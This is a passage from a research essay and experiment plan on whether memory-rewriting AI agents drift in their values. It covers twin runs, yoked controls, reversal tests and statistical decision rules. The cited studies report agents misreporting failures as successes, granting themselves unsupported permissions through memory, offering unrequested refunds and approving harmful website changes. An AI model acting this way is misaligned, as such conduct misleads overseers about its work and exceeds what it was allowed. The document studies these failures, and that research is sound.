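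A version about values would need twin starting memories that differ in one value, and tasks whose outcomes favour neither twin. The payment assistant, for example, could process the same 400 cases with a rewrite after every 1, 8 or 32. The experimenter would then track the gap between twins by number of cases and by number of rewrites. About twenty replicates per schedule would be enough to estimate how the variance between them changes. The experimenter should measure task success separately, since an assistant can become worse at its job without changing what it favours.

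### Lost rules can leave the task score unchanged

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how full a coding agent's context could get before the agent had to replace it with a summary. The GPT models made 15 to 28 summaries per run on average at a threshold of 160,000 tokens, and 0.7 to 2 at 380,000. The threshold made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when it summarized often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

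In one set of tasks, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying from the original, no internet access, and no wrapping of the original in new code. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. The agent could recover its progress from its files, but the rules were only in the first message. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Most of what we would call an assistant's values concerns how to work and what to leave alone, so an experimenter who watched only task scores could miss their loss.

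The losses also seem to slow down. If every summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten, but about one of the three was. The first summary may be unusually destructive, much like the first rewrite of a page that a person wrote. (The runs that reach a tenth summary may also differ from those that stop after one.)

### Three thresholds for revising a self-description

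*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) varied how often agents rewrote a description of their own values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. It placed 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. The agents' original personalities ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed copy of its original description and a copy it could edit. Agents rated the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, and when an agent's total reached a threshold, it reread both copies and decided whether to revise the editable one.

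| Threshold | Revisions | Average time of first revision | Survivors after 40 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 of 25 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 of 25 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 of 25 |

Lower thresholds led to more and earlier revisions, as one would expect from the trigger. But each threshold was run only once, and the agents in a run shared one world. Even if we treat the agents as independent, a difference as large as 5 out of 25 versus 1 out of 25 would arise by chance about one time in five.

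More revisions also aren't evidence that differences grow. At every threshold, each revision came from a different agent (at threshold 40, five agents made one revision each). No agent in this comparison revised its description twice, so there is no series of rewrites from which to estimate a loop gain. The comparison also had no twins, and with only one run per threshold, we can't measure how the spread between runs grows.

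Deaths bias the comparison between thresholds. An agent that runs out of water before reaching the threshold never revises its description, and a higher threshold requires it to survive longer. The revisions at threshold 150 therefore come from hardier or luckier agents than those at 40. In an earlier set of nine longer runs, a water trader named Hale died before reflecting in six runs and revised his description five times in another. Ng and colleagues reduced a related bias by saving every agent's description at fixed intervals, whether or not it had just changed, and again at the end of the run. These records include dead agents' last descriptions but not the revisions they would have made had they lived. Keeping all agents alive, at least in one condition, would remove the problem.

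The threshold, like batch size, also changes how much an agent has experienced before each revision. The original description is always visible, which could keep pulling revisions back towards it or, as Ng and colleagues note, suggest to the agent that it should have changed. They plan a version that hides the original description. They also stress that a revised description may not match the agent's behaviour, so value probes would still be necessary.

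### Does compressing the context reset drift?

Across the 169 compactions in Ding and colleagues' recorded coding sessions, drift changed by an average of only −0.03 points. Before the analysis, they had decided to treat a change within 0.08 points in either direction as negligible, so they conclude that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift. Frequent summaries might keep an agent close to its starting behaviour if each one removed most traces of what had happened in a session, but Ding and colleagues found no such effect.

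The result rules out a complete reset, but the margin is wide compared with the drift. Across all sessions, the main judge's scores for real sessions and filler differed by only 0.165 points on average. Taken at face value, a fall of 0.03 from 0.165 corresponds to a g of about 0.82 per compaction, which would leave 14% of the gap after ten compactions. The margin of 0.08 is compatible with any g from about 0.5 to 1.5, a range that includes all three regimes.

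An average change near zero can also hide strong contraction. If compaction lowered large gaps and raised small ones, pulling every session toward the same level, the changes would cancel out. Plotting the gap after each compaction against the gap before it would be more informative, with two independent readings of the earlier gap so that measurement error isn't mistaken for a restoring force. The slope would estimate the loop gain for compaction alone.

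### Losses in writing, retrieval and use

When a planted difference disappears from behaviour, the agent may have failed to write it down, failed to retrieve it, or read it and ignored it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* separates these failures by testing the agent on the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory normally. In the second, it gets the relevant entries from its own memory without searching. In the third, it gets the relevant passages of the original history, so neither writing nor retrieval can go wrong.

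If the accuracies are 55%, 70% and 90%, retrieval accounts for 15 percentage points of the errors, writing for 20, and use for the remaining 10. The benchmark's breakdown is meant as a guide to where repairs should start, not as an exact division of causes.

The method was applied to ten memory systems over 50 sessions. With GPT-6 Luna, a memory that kept condensing itself to fit a limit had lost 97% of the facts by the end, but it gave outdated answers for 4% of the facts that had changed. A simple store of all past passages lost nothing, but it gave outdated answers for 54% of the changed facts. A value that the original page mentions once and no later event brings up is like a fact that never changes, so a condensing memory is likely to lose it. With a store that keeps everything, the agent may keep acting on a value that a later note has replaced.

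The same three conditions can explain why a gap between twins shrinks. Suppose the gap in value score is 1 with the original notes, 0.5 with the relevant entries from the twins' present memories, and 0.2 in normal use. Writing has then removed 0.5 of the gap, and retrieval hides another 0.3. The hidden part is still in memory and can affect the agent again when a task brings up the right note, but the removed part is lost unless an older copy survives.

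## What happens when feedback is changed or removed?

Suppose the assistant holds a suspicious payment. By evening it may have heard nothing more, decided for itself that holding was right, learned from the bank that the payment was genuine, or received a complaint from a manager who dislikes delays. Each case can lead to a different note, so an experiment on feedback needs at least four levels:

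| Level | What the assistant learns about its decisions | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing | Baseline |
| Self-assessment | Its own verdict | Raises g |
| Independent check | A verdict based on evidence it can't edit | Lowers g |
| User who rewards one trait | Praise for speed, whatever the outcome | Adds a constant push |

Suppose that without feedback g is 0.9 and the fixed point is 5. A user who praises speed every day might add 0.1 to each new score. This moves the fixed point to 6 but leaves g at 0.9, so twins still converge. An auditor who corrects a fifth of any departure from 5 lowers g to 0.72. If the assistant judges its decisions by its own notes, notes that favour speed will make quick decisions look better. If this adds 0.15 to the next score for every point above 5, g rises to 1.05 and differences grow.

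Real feedback can both push the assistant and change g. If a user praises speed only when the assistant has been quick, the push depends on the assistant's behaviour, and this dependence also raises g. The experimenter can't tell a push from a change in g by the average score alone, and so needs twin runs at every level.

An agent without feedback may record successes that never happened. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a tool, then silently changed the tool before a second task. In one set of tests, the meaning of a number changed (priority 1 might go from highest to lowest, for example) and the documentation didn't explain the change. Agents succeeded 63% of the time without earlier experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. In another set, with full documentation, agents with outdated experience reported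 success in 347 of their 348 failures, so an agent that saved those reports to memory would store false successes.

A user who rewards one trait can also cause odd behavior. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents read histories of past actions and user ratings. A service agent learned to associate refunds with high ratings and offered refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers prepared these histories, so the experiment tested how agents use memory but not how they write it. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model rewrote its own memory after criticism from a user, replacing the note "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy".

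### Cutting the loop but keeping the notes

When feedback from the world is switched off, the loop through memory continues because the agent still reads what it wrote. Clearing the memory stops that loop but also removes useful information. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) split runs into copies that continued with their memory intact, blank, or replaced by equally long notes from another task. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank memory and by 11.5 with notes from the other task. If an agent's values changed after its memory was cleared, the missing information could be the reason.

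A yoked control removes the feedback but keeps the information. One assistant, the donor, works normally. A second, yoked assistant does the same tasks but reads the donor's page every morning instead of its own. The experimenter scores the page the yoked assistant writes each evening and then discards it, so the assistant never reads what it wrote.

Suppose a user's praise adds 0.1 per rewrite and g is 0.9, so each rewrite keeps 90% of the earlier shift. After twenty rewrites, an assistant that reads its own notes has shifted by 0.88. A yoked assistant that has the same user but reads the notes of a donor with a neutral user has shifted by only 0.1. The remaining 0.78 comes from the loop through memory.

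The same design shows how much of the spread between runs comes from the loop. A donor and its yoked partner differ only by the noise of one rewrite, however long the experiment lasts. With s = 0.2, their average squared difference is 0.08. After twenty rewrites, the average squared difference between two ordinary replicates is 0.22 at g = 0.8, 1.6 for a random walk and about 17 at g = 1.1.

The yoked control is still a proposal for agents that rewrite their own notes, but researchers have used yoked controls in related settings. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trains the weights of two copies of a model with the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) trains networks that normally receive their own last message as input. In the yoked version, that message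 is replaced with one of their messages from another episode.

The donor's pages should come from real runs. Xu and colleagues found that hand-written histories can hide the harm from outdated experience, because agents copy any checking step that the researchers write into them. Even a real page may mention decisions that the yoked assistant didn't make, a mismatch that scripted tasks reduce but can't remove.

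Feedback and memory can also interact. In the tool-choice experiment by Nakayashiki, models that read a lesson written after a chance failure picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time if the previous run had failed, but only 0.2% of the time if it had succeeded. An experiment that varied the memory only after successful runs would have found almost no effect.

The instructions for writing the lesson mattered too. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

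*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment on the feedback loop. A model kept a record of what an agent had permission to do. For three rounds, the researchers added the agent's action log to the history on which this record was based, while a control received the same updates with neutral content. The model created 171 permission records supported only by the agent's log, compared with 4 in the control. By the third round, the agent's rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 points below the control's. Adding the log only once had no effect, so a single-write test would have missed the problem. Three rounds are too few to distinguish a steady trend from amplification.

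### Which experiences should an agent keep?

Feedback can also decide what enters memory. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Each agent looked up similar past tasks and used its stored answers as examples. The more similar a past task was to the new one, the more closely the new answer resembled the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It lets errors spread, because a wrong answer in memory leads to another wrong answer, which may then enter memory.

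They started each agent with the same memory and compared four rules for adding to it:

| What enters memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that pass a check against the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The strict check worked best for all three agents, but even a poor check can help. Under the third rule, the health agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly, while the language model approved about 1,780 answers, so at least 58% of the approved answers were wrong. The health agent's accuracy was still more than twice as high as when every answer entered memory. For the driving agent, however, the same kind of check gave worse results than adding nothing to memory.

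Whether deletion helps also depends on the quality of the check. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as judge.

To isolate the effect of errors, the study let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its stored answers with the correct paths, so that its mistakes could not return to it. The gap between the normal and corrected versions kept widening under the two looser rules but closed under the strict one. The widening doesn't prove amplification, because the memory began with 180 sound examples and gradually filled with the agent's own answers, which would widen the gap for a while even in a contracting loop. The study measured task success, so it doesn't show whether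 values spread in the same way.

### Errors that return through rules

Wang and colleagues, who described how an agent can relearn a faulty rule from its old records, also tested whether it helps to discard rules after use. Their agents did household, shopping and science tasks in text environments, over ten rounds of fifty training tasks each. In four comparisons, agents either stored the guidance they had written for a task or discarded it after one use.

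Discarding was better than storing in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with storing.

The evidence that faulty rules produce new faulty rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules derived from tasks where the agent had seen a flagged rule were flagged more often, by up to 55 percentage points. But a sound rule could be flagged because the agent retrieves it mainly on difficult tasks, and rules derived from those tasks might be flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim a causal effect.

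Leaving rules out at random would solve this problem. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) similarly uses randomised experiments instead of the model's own judgement to decide which lessons to keep.

In a direct test on thirty tasks, Wang and colleagues gave an agent correct rules, incorrect rules or none. It succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct rules, 20% with incorrect rules and 23% with none, so it completed about one fewer task with incorrect rules than with no rules.

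Having GPT-5.5 vet new rules before storage raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the agent that normally discarded its guidance was given the vetted rules, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approval by a separate model evidently doesn't guarantee that a stored rule will help.

### What can the checker see?

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, varied who decides whether a change is an improvement. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups by simulated users, and it had no access to the simulator. Accepted changes stayed on the site, and rejected ones were undone. There were three runs of six changes for each kind of decision, starting from about 33 sign-ups:

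| Basis for the decision | Changes accepted | Harmful share of accepted changes | Best sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's reading of the site | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement every time, so its verdict contained no information. The database agent that graded its own memory was only slightly better, approving 76% of its wrong answers. The stronger model was more selective, but it also rejected three of the eight real improvements. The last row has to be 0% because that rule accepted only changes that raised the count.

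Park and Choi then tried a task with requirements that anyone could check on the site, such as a form with exactly three steps. The stronger model no longer accepted any useless changes, so in the first task it had apparently lacked information rather than ability. The agent's own verdict was still unreliable, since half of the changes it accepted added nothing.

They also tested whether measured sign-ups helped mainly by giving the agent numbers to learn from. When the agent learned only whether each change had been accepted, it still reached 110.0 sign-ups, which is indistinguishable from 113.0 with three runs per condition.

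In this loop, changes carried over through the website rather than through a page of notes, but the access problem is the same. A reviewer who reads only the payment assistant's notes can't tell whether a payment it held was fraudulent.

An independent measurement can also shift an agent's values. The simulator counted only sign-ups, so it rewarded removing an email verification step, while the stronger model objected that this would let in unverified users. A check that measured only how quickly the assistant processed payments would be independent, but it would have much the same effect as a user who rewards speed.

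### Applying a push and removing it

The experimenter can also change the feedback during a run. In a reversal test, users might praise speed for ten rewrites and then stop, while a second group of runs never receives the praise. If the praise adds 0.2 per rewrite, the average difference between the groups should be:

| Loop gain | When the praise stops | 10 rewrites later | 20 rewrites later |
|---|---|---|---|
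| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 8.3 | Limited by the scale |

A full return after the push indicates that the loop contracts to one fixed point, at least within the range the push covered. A lasting shift is harder to interpret because the loop may be a random walk, the push may have moved the run into another basin, or the cause may still be in memory, such as a note that users want quick answers.

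Varying the strength and duration of the push helps to distinguish the first two explanations. In a random walk, half the push leaves half the shift, whereas with two basins a weak or short push leaves no lasting shift. On the earlier curve with fixed points at −1 and 1, a run that starts at −1 and is pushed by 0.1 per rewrite never rises above about −0.84, so it returns to −1 when the push ends. A push of 0.2 per rewrite moves the run across the border between the basins at the thirteenth rewrite, so the run goes back to −1 if the push stops after ten rewrites but continues to 1 if it stops after fifteen. The experimenter can test the third explanation by deleting the note in some copies of the agent.

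The content of an inserted passage may matter as well as its size. In Kaplanski's text loops, passages that repeated the same content moved 54% to 58% of the runs out of their original cluster, while passages that combined different content moved 74% to 79%.

Slow recovery can look like a permanent shift. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis, the dependence of a system's state on its past path, in an agent whose mood is a number that software updates. Hysteresis, measured as the area between the curves for the mood's fall and its recovery, was 4.36 with simple smoothing and 21.19 with strong momentum. A positive area doesn't prove a lasting shift, because simple smoothing is a form of contraction and the mood should eventually return to normal under it.

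*CrystalMem* (2026) shrinks an agent's memory to a quarter of its size and then restores it. It reports both the area and how much of the agent's ability is still missing at the end. For a reversal test, the equivalent of the second measure is more useful, provided the experimenter waits long enough before measuring it.

### Did the agent keep its old values?

Tallam's experiment with the cautious and decisive self-descriptions resembles a reversal test for values. GPT-4.1-mini answered the five test questions, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7. The full set of conditions also included an agent with the decisive self-description but no memories:

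| Self-description | Memories of users who rewarded speed | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No | 2.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 |
| Cautious again | Yes | 5.4 |

The retained share, (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, may be too high. The top of the scale is 7, so the full shift could have been larger than the 5 points measured.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. In one training message, a user asked the agent to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that had been cautious throughout might have stored the same request and also scored 5.4. Testing this would require a group that met the same users but never had the decisive self-description.

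Tallam tested the agent after its self-description was restored, without letting it write any more memories. That corresponds to the first column of the reversal table, where even a strongly contracting loop still has its full shift. The 0.68 therefore measures how much the memories influenced the agent's answers, not whether that influence would last.

Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks with three random seeds. Instead of using a judge, it measured how far the embedding of each answer was from that of the control's answer:

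| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited self-description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited self-description and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Restored self-description and memory | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The average retained share was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude. But adding memory to the edited self-description increased the distance by only about 0.05, and Tallam acknowledges that any extra text might have changed the answers. The memory was the same fifty generic technical questions and answers whichever self-description the agent had, so the restored agent seems to have carried nothing over from the edited phase. Its distance from the control therefore can't be a lasting effect of the edit. The pilot also compared the control's answers with themselves, which set the noise floor to zero without measuring it.

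A larger planned follow-up will collect 2,700 answers from three models under six conditions. One new condition restores the original self-description and clears the memory. As Tallam points out, the models keep nothing between calls, so this agent receives the same input as the control. Any difference between the two can come only from sampling noise, and one of the planned criteria is met automatically. For an agent with archives or logs, the condition could reveal a hidden copy of the old notes.

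The other new condition distinguishes between the explanations by combining the restored self-description with neutral filler of the same length as the memories. If the filler changes the answers as much as the memories do, extra text is enough to explain the change. If the answers stay close to the control's, the content of the memories is responsible.

Swapping memories between agents is another way to separate the influence of memory from that of a self-description. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) did this while each agent kept its persona. Neither memory nor persona dominated, though memory had slightly more influence.

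To test whether an agent will return to its earlier values, the agent with the restored self-description must keep working and rewriting its notes, with users who favour neither speed nor caution. Neutral filler or an exchange can't show this. The experimenter would probe both this agent and one that never had the edit after 1, 5, 10 and 20 rewrites.

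## What would a complete experiment look like?

None of the studies so far combines all these tests for one value in one agent. The plan below combines them for the company's assistant, which now rewrites a one-page description of itself every evening. The value is speed versus caution, scored from 0 (always waits) to 10 (always acts at once). The numbers in the plan are proposals. They assume each rewrite adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a pilot could show that the experiment needs more or fewer runs.

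The assistant keeps no archive or log, so it rereads only the page. Each working day it faces five scripted decisions, which are the same in every run and have outcomes that favour neither speed nor caution.

### Stage 1: can the probes tell pages apart?

The probes are 20 borderline cases, such as a payment to a new supplier whose address is slightly wrong. For each case, a copy of the assistant picks one of four actions, from releasing the payment at once to holding it until an investigation ends. The actions score 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0, and the average over the 20 cases is one reading. A program can look up the scores, so this stage needs no judge model.

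The probes ask for decisions because stated commitments may not vary. Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked their models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A judge rated the commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, but the models still broke the rules in 3% to 6% of the runs with the standard notes. If we asked the assistant how cautious it was, its answer could likewise stay at the maximum while its decisions changed.

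The experimenter then freezes ten pages, two at each of five levels, and takes 30 readings of each. If single readings of the same page have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of four readings has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is good enough for the later stages. If the standard deviation of the four-reading average is above 0.2, or if pages at neighbouring levels get overlapping scores, the experimenter should replace some of the cases before going on.

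### Stage 2: one write from forty pages

The five levels are 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8. More extreme levels would make runs more likely to reach the ends of the scale. A random walk that starts at 1 has roughly a 20% chance of reaching the bottom within twenty rewrites, compared with about 2% for one that starts at 2.

Each level has eight pages, all in the assistant's own prose. Five copies of the assistant read each page, work for one day and each write a new page, which gives the single-write curve.

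The experimenter needs eight pages per level because pages with equal scores can still have different effects. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave a coding agent a short value statement and let it improve its own programs over 15 sessions. On a contest problem, agents told to prefer bold changes scored about 572,000 on average, and agents told to prefer proven methods scored about 512,000. When the researchers rephrased the bold statement as a set of strict rules, the score fell to about 560,000, a fifth of the way to the cautious result. (The rephrased statement was also longer, so the framing may not be the whole cause.)

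Before stage 3, the experimenter simulates long runs from the measured curve and records the predicted averages, spreads and end points.

### Stage 3: twins and replicates from five levels

| Starting pages | Pages | Runs per page | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pages, four per level | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Twins of these pages, with one planted sentence | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Paraphrases of the middle pages | 4 | 5 | 20 |
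| Middle pages with an irrelevant sentence | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The planted sentence favours speed on half the twin pages and caution on the other half. It should be strong enough to move the score by about 1 after the first write. Every run lasts twenty rewrites. The software saves every page, and the experimenter takes four readings after each of rewrites 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

The 20 runs with an irrelevant sentence are worth including because unrelated text may itself affect performance. Liang and colleagues gave some agents a placebo, off-task text about as long as a value statement. It made no clear difference on five of their six tasks, but in a number-puzzle game the agents with the placebo scored significantly worse than agents given neither text.

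The same researchers have come close to running this stage. In one follow-up, the agents could revise their own value statements in every session, with ten runs for each of six starting conditions. The average scores of the six conditions spanned about 60,000 points when the statements were fixed and about 20,000 when the agents could revise them.

This could be contraction, but the scores measure the quality of the programs, not what the agents favoured. The revised statements also grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task, so the original values may have survived in the text but had less influence on the work. Value probes on the revised statements would help distinguish these two explanations.

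### Stage 4: capacity, frequency and feedback

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Page limit | 200 words (padded with neutral text), or 1,000 words |
| Rewriting | Every day, or every fifth day |
| Feedback | None, the assistant's own verdict, an independent check, or a user who praises speed |

Each of the 16 combinations gets 20 runs, 10 starting at 3.5 and 10 at 6.5, and every run lasts 50 working days. Testing all combinations together is efficient because all 320 runs help estimate each factor's effect. Under a random walk, the gap between the two starting groups after ten rewrites would have a 90% margin of error of about 0.47 for one combination and about 0.16 for all the runs with the same page limit.

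The experimenter probes every run after days 5, 10, 25 and 50, and also probes the daily rewriters after day 1, so that runs can be compared after equal numbers of days and after equal numbers of rewrites. In the runs where the user praises speed, the praise stops after day 25 to test whether its effect reverses. If one kind of feedback clearly changes g, 20 more runs with a yoked control can show how much of the effect passes through the assistant's own notes.

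### How many model calls does it take?

For any set of runs,

calls = runs × (days × decisions per day + rewrites + pages probed × readings × cases).

A run in stage 3 takes 20 × 5 + 20 + 5 × 4 × 20 = 520 calls. The total for the whole plan is:

| Stage | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe reliability | 10 × 30 × 20 | 6,000 |
| 2. Single write | 200 × (5 + 1 + 80) + 40 × 80 | 20,400 |
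| 3. Twins and replicates | 240 × 520 + 28 × 80 | 127,040 |
| 4. Daily rewriting | 160 × (250 + 50 + 400) | 112,000 |
| 4. Rewriting every fifth day | 160 × (250 + 10 + 320) | 92,800 |
| Total | | 358,240 |

(The second terms in stages 2 and 3 are for scoring the starting pages. The user's messages are scripted, and the assistant gives its own verdict in the same call as the rewrite.)

More than three quarters of the calls in a stage 3 run go to probing. *Finding the Optimal Number of Persons (N) and Time Points (T)* (2023) describes the same trade-off for studies of people, where including a person has one cost and each measurement has another. Here a run takes 120 calls before any probing, and each probed page adds 80. If the experimenter probed only after the first and last rewrites, the calls budgeted for 240 runs would cover 445.

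Psychologists have to decide in advance when to measure, because they can't go back and measure last month's mood. An experimenter who has saved the agent's memory pages can probe the first and last pages of every run straight away and the ones in between later.

On a limited budget, the experimenter could skip stages 2 and 4 and run only 50 assistants: five levels, two pages per level and five runs per page, without planted sentences. Taking two readings after each of rewrites 1, 5 and 20 would require 12,000 calls, and a shorter reliability test would add 2,000. The total is 4% of the calls in the full experiment. Because the starts are far apart, this version can still identify the regime if the loop is close to linear. But ten runs per level may be too few to find two basins, and the design can't show whether one sentence matters or why the loop behaves as it does.

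### The run is the unit of analysis

After twenty rewrites, the 20 unperturbed runs at one level give 1,600 probe answers. If the loop is a random walk, the average score of these answers has a standard error of about 0.20. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would calculate 0.04 instead and could mistake chance for an effect.

Runs from the same page may also resemble each other. If m runs share a page and their results correlate at r, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent runs. Tallam applied this formula to the pilot with restored self-descriptions, where each estimate came from 30 values in three groups of ten, and found that the 30 values gave as much information as 18 to 27 independent ones. For the follow-up, Tallam planned for a correlation of 0.17. With five runs per page, that would increase every standard error in stage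 3 by 30%, and the figures below include this increase. An experimenter who computes an interval by resampling should draw whole pages, each with all its runs.

When agents share a world, the unit of analysis is the world. Ng and colleagues ran their desert simulation nine times with 25 agents each time, producing 225 life stories. They treat these as repeated observations of the same 25 characters rather than 225 independent cases, because every run used the same 25 starting profiles. The agents in each run also shared one environment. The company's assistants never meet, so each run in this experiment counts as a separate case.

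When people are measured repeatedly, the established advice is to add more people rather than more measurements. In simulations by Schultzberg and Muthén (2018), reported in *Number of Subjects and Time Points Needed for Multilevel Time-Series Analysis*, many subjects with few time points gave substantially better estimates than few subjects with many. For more complex models, *Modeling within-level latent interaction effects in multilevel vector-autoregressive models* recommends at least 50 people and 50 time points if everyone follows the same rule, and 100 or more of each if the rule varies from person to person. *Idiographic interrater reliability measures for intensive longitudinal multirater data* found that 100 people with 100 time points were enough to estimate shared effects, but a reliable estimate for one person required 200 time points.

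Stage 3 has many runs by these standards, but only five measurements in each. Its main advantage is that the experimenter can choose where each run starts, which nobody can do with a person's mood.

The standard planning tools don't fit this problem either. The power calculator in *Selection of the Number of Participants in Intensive Longitudinal Studies* (Lafit, Adolf and colleagues, 2021) requires the equivalent of g to lie between −1 and 1, which excludes random walks and amplification. The one in *Finding the Optimal Number of Persons (N) and Time Points (T)* assumes constant variance over time and tests whether an effect differs from 0, whereas this experiment has to test whether g differs from 1. Lafit and colleagues' general method still applies, which is to simulate the planned experiment a thousand times for each possible answer, analyse every simulated data set, and count how often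 the analysis gets the answer right.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

No experiment can show that g is exactly 1. If a test doesn't detect a difference from 1, g may be close to 1, or there may have been too few runs. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a standard remedy. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference from 1 that would matter, which sets a lower and an upper bound. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether g is below the lower bound and one for whether it is above the upper bound. If the tests reject both possibilities, g is close enough to 1 for practical purposes. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for g lies entirely between the bounds.

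We have to set the bounds from knowledge of the subject, not from the data. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives the example of a treatment that changes a protein's level by less than 5%, which a biologist might consider too small to matter. For the assistant, suppose we call a gap stable if, after twenty rewrites, it is between two thirds and one and a half times its original size. The bounds for g are then 0.98 and 1.02.

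Stage 3 is precise enough for this margin. If g is truly 1, the twins' gap of 1 has a standard error of about 0.16 after the last rewrite, and the 90% interval for g should be about 0.984 to 1.012. The spread starts give a narrower interval. If g is truly 0.97, the interval from the twins alone would typically be too wide to decide the question (0.95 to 0.99), but the interval from the spread starts would be narrow enough (0.965 to 0.974).

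Stage 2 can't establish a random walk by itself. If pages with equal scores have effects that differ by 0.5, we can estimate the slope only to within about 0.06 with forty pages, and would need about 380 pages to estimate it to within 0.02.

A margin is also valid only for the time span it was chosen for. At g = 0.98, two thirds of a gap remains after twenty rewrites, but less than 1% remains after 250 rewrites, which is a working year. To call the loop a random walk over a whole year, we would need bounds on g of about 0.998 and 1.002, and stage 3 can't estimate g that precisely.

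### The decision table

| | Twin gap | Replicate variance | Spread starts | Single-write slope | After the praise stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Shrinks | Levels off | Meet at one score | Below 1 | Shift fades |
| Random walk | Stays the same | Grows in a straight line | Stay apart | Near 1, on the diagonal | Shift stays |
| Amplification | Grows | Grows faster and faster | Move further apart | Above 1 | Shift grows |
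| Steady trend | Stays the same | Grows in a straight line | All move equally far | Near 1, off the diagonal | Shift stays, trend goes on |
| Two basins | Closes within a basin, widens across the border | Jumps near the border, then levels off | End at two scores | Above 1 in the middle, below 1 on both sides | Fades after a weak push, stays after a strong one |

Five columns offer five chances to find the answer one was hoping for, so the plan has to name one main test. Here it is the slope of the last score on the score after the first write, over all 200 base and twin runs, converted to a g per rewrite. The experimenter first plots the last scores against the first. If they form two groups, a single slope would mislead, and the experimenter estimates g separately at each level. Otherwise:

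- Contraction: the 90% interval for g lies entirely below 0.98.
- Random walk or steady trend: the interval lies entirely between 0.98 and 1.02. The average change over all runs tells the two apart.
- Amplification: the interval lies entirely above 1.02.
- Undecided: the interval includes 0.98 or 1.02, or another column clearly contradicts the main test.

An undecided result can call for two different responses. If the interval is too wide, the experimenter needs more runs. If the columns conflict, more runs won't help, because the likely cause is something the design left out, such as a file the assistant can reread or a second value that feeds the first. (If scores alternate above and below a level, g is negative, and these rules don't apply.)

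The experimenter should write the rules as a program before the first run and test it on simulated data for every row of the table. This could catch mistakes like the one in Tallam's pilot, where the written plan required the effect to appear in both models but the program that computed the verdict required it in only one. The effect appeared in both, so the mistake didn't change the verdict, and Tallam disclosed it. The evidence for the plan's date also came from Tallam's own private records. Before running the follow-up, Tallam intends to register a digital fingerprint of the plan with a public timestamp service.

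### A contraction that disappears

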